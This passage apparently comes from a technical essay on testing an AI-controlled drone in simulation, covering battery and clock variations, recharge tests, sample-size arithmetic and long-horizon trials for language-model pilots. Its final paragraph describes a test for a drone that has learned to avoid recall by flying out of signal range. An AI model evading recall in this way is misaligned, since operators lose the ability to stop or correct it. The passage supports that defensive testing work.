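Before the drone enters service, the operator can test it in simulation with learning switched off. Ten battery levels, five mission times and 20 positions give 1,000 situations to test. The operator lowers the battery level from full to nearly empty, raises it again and records the drone's choices at each level. The choices should change as the battery drains and change back as it recharges. The operator then varies the clock in the same way, and then both readings together.

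The next stage is the recharge test, which follows a month of low-battery missions with learning at the dock. The operator tests the drone with only the battery restored, then only the clock, and then both. If the original choices return only when both are restored, each reading was affecting behaviour temporarily. If they don't return, the operator can look for the cause by comparing the drone with a second one that flew the same missions well charged, and by offering a choice between a photograph and an unneeded charge.

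With 100 choices per situation and the usual 5% threshold, about 50 of the 1,000 situations would appear to have changed by chance even if none had. Repeating the test on those 50 would leave two or three. If the drone picks a move 73% of the time, the operator needs about 1,300 choices before and 1,300 after to have an 80% chance of detecting a change of 5 percentage points in that rate.

The tests also have to last long enough. GPT-4o mini's failure with two quantities began at step 42, so a 30-step trial would have missed it. If a language model flies the drone, the operator should test it on complete missions, keeping the context between missions in some trials and clearing it in others.

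Two more tests cover problems that restoring the battery can't reveal. In the first, the operator makes the gauge read 80% when the real charge is 30%, and checks that the second meter sends the drone home. In the second, the drone can fly behind a building where the recall signal doesn't reach, but it has to give up a photograph to go there. If it often goes behind the building when recalls are likely, and rarely when they aren't, it has learned to avoid recall. The operator should then correct its training before it flies over a real flood.
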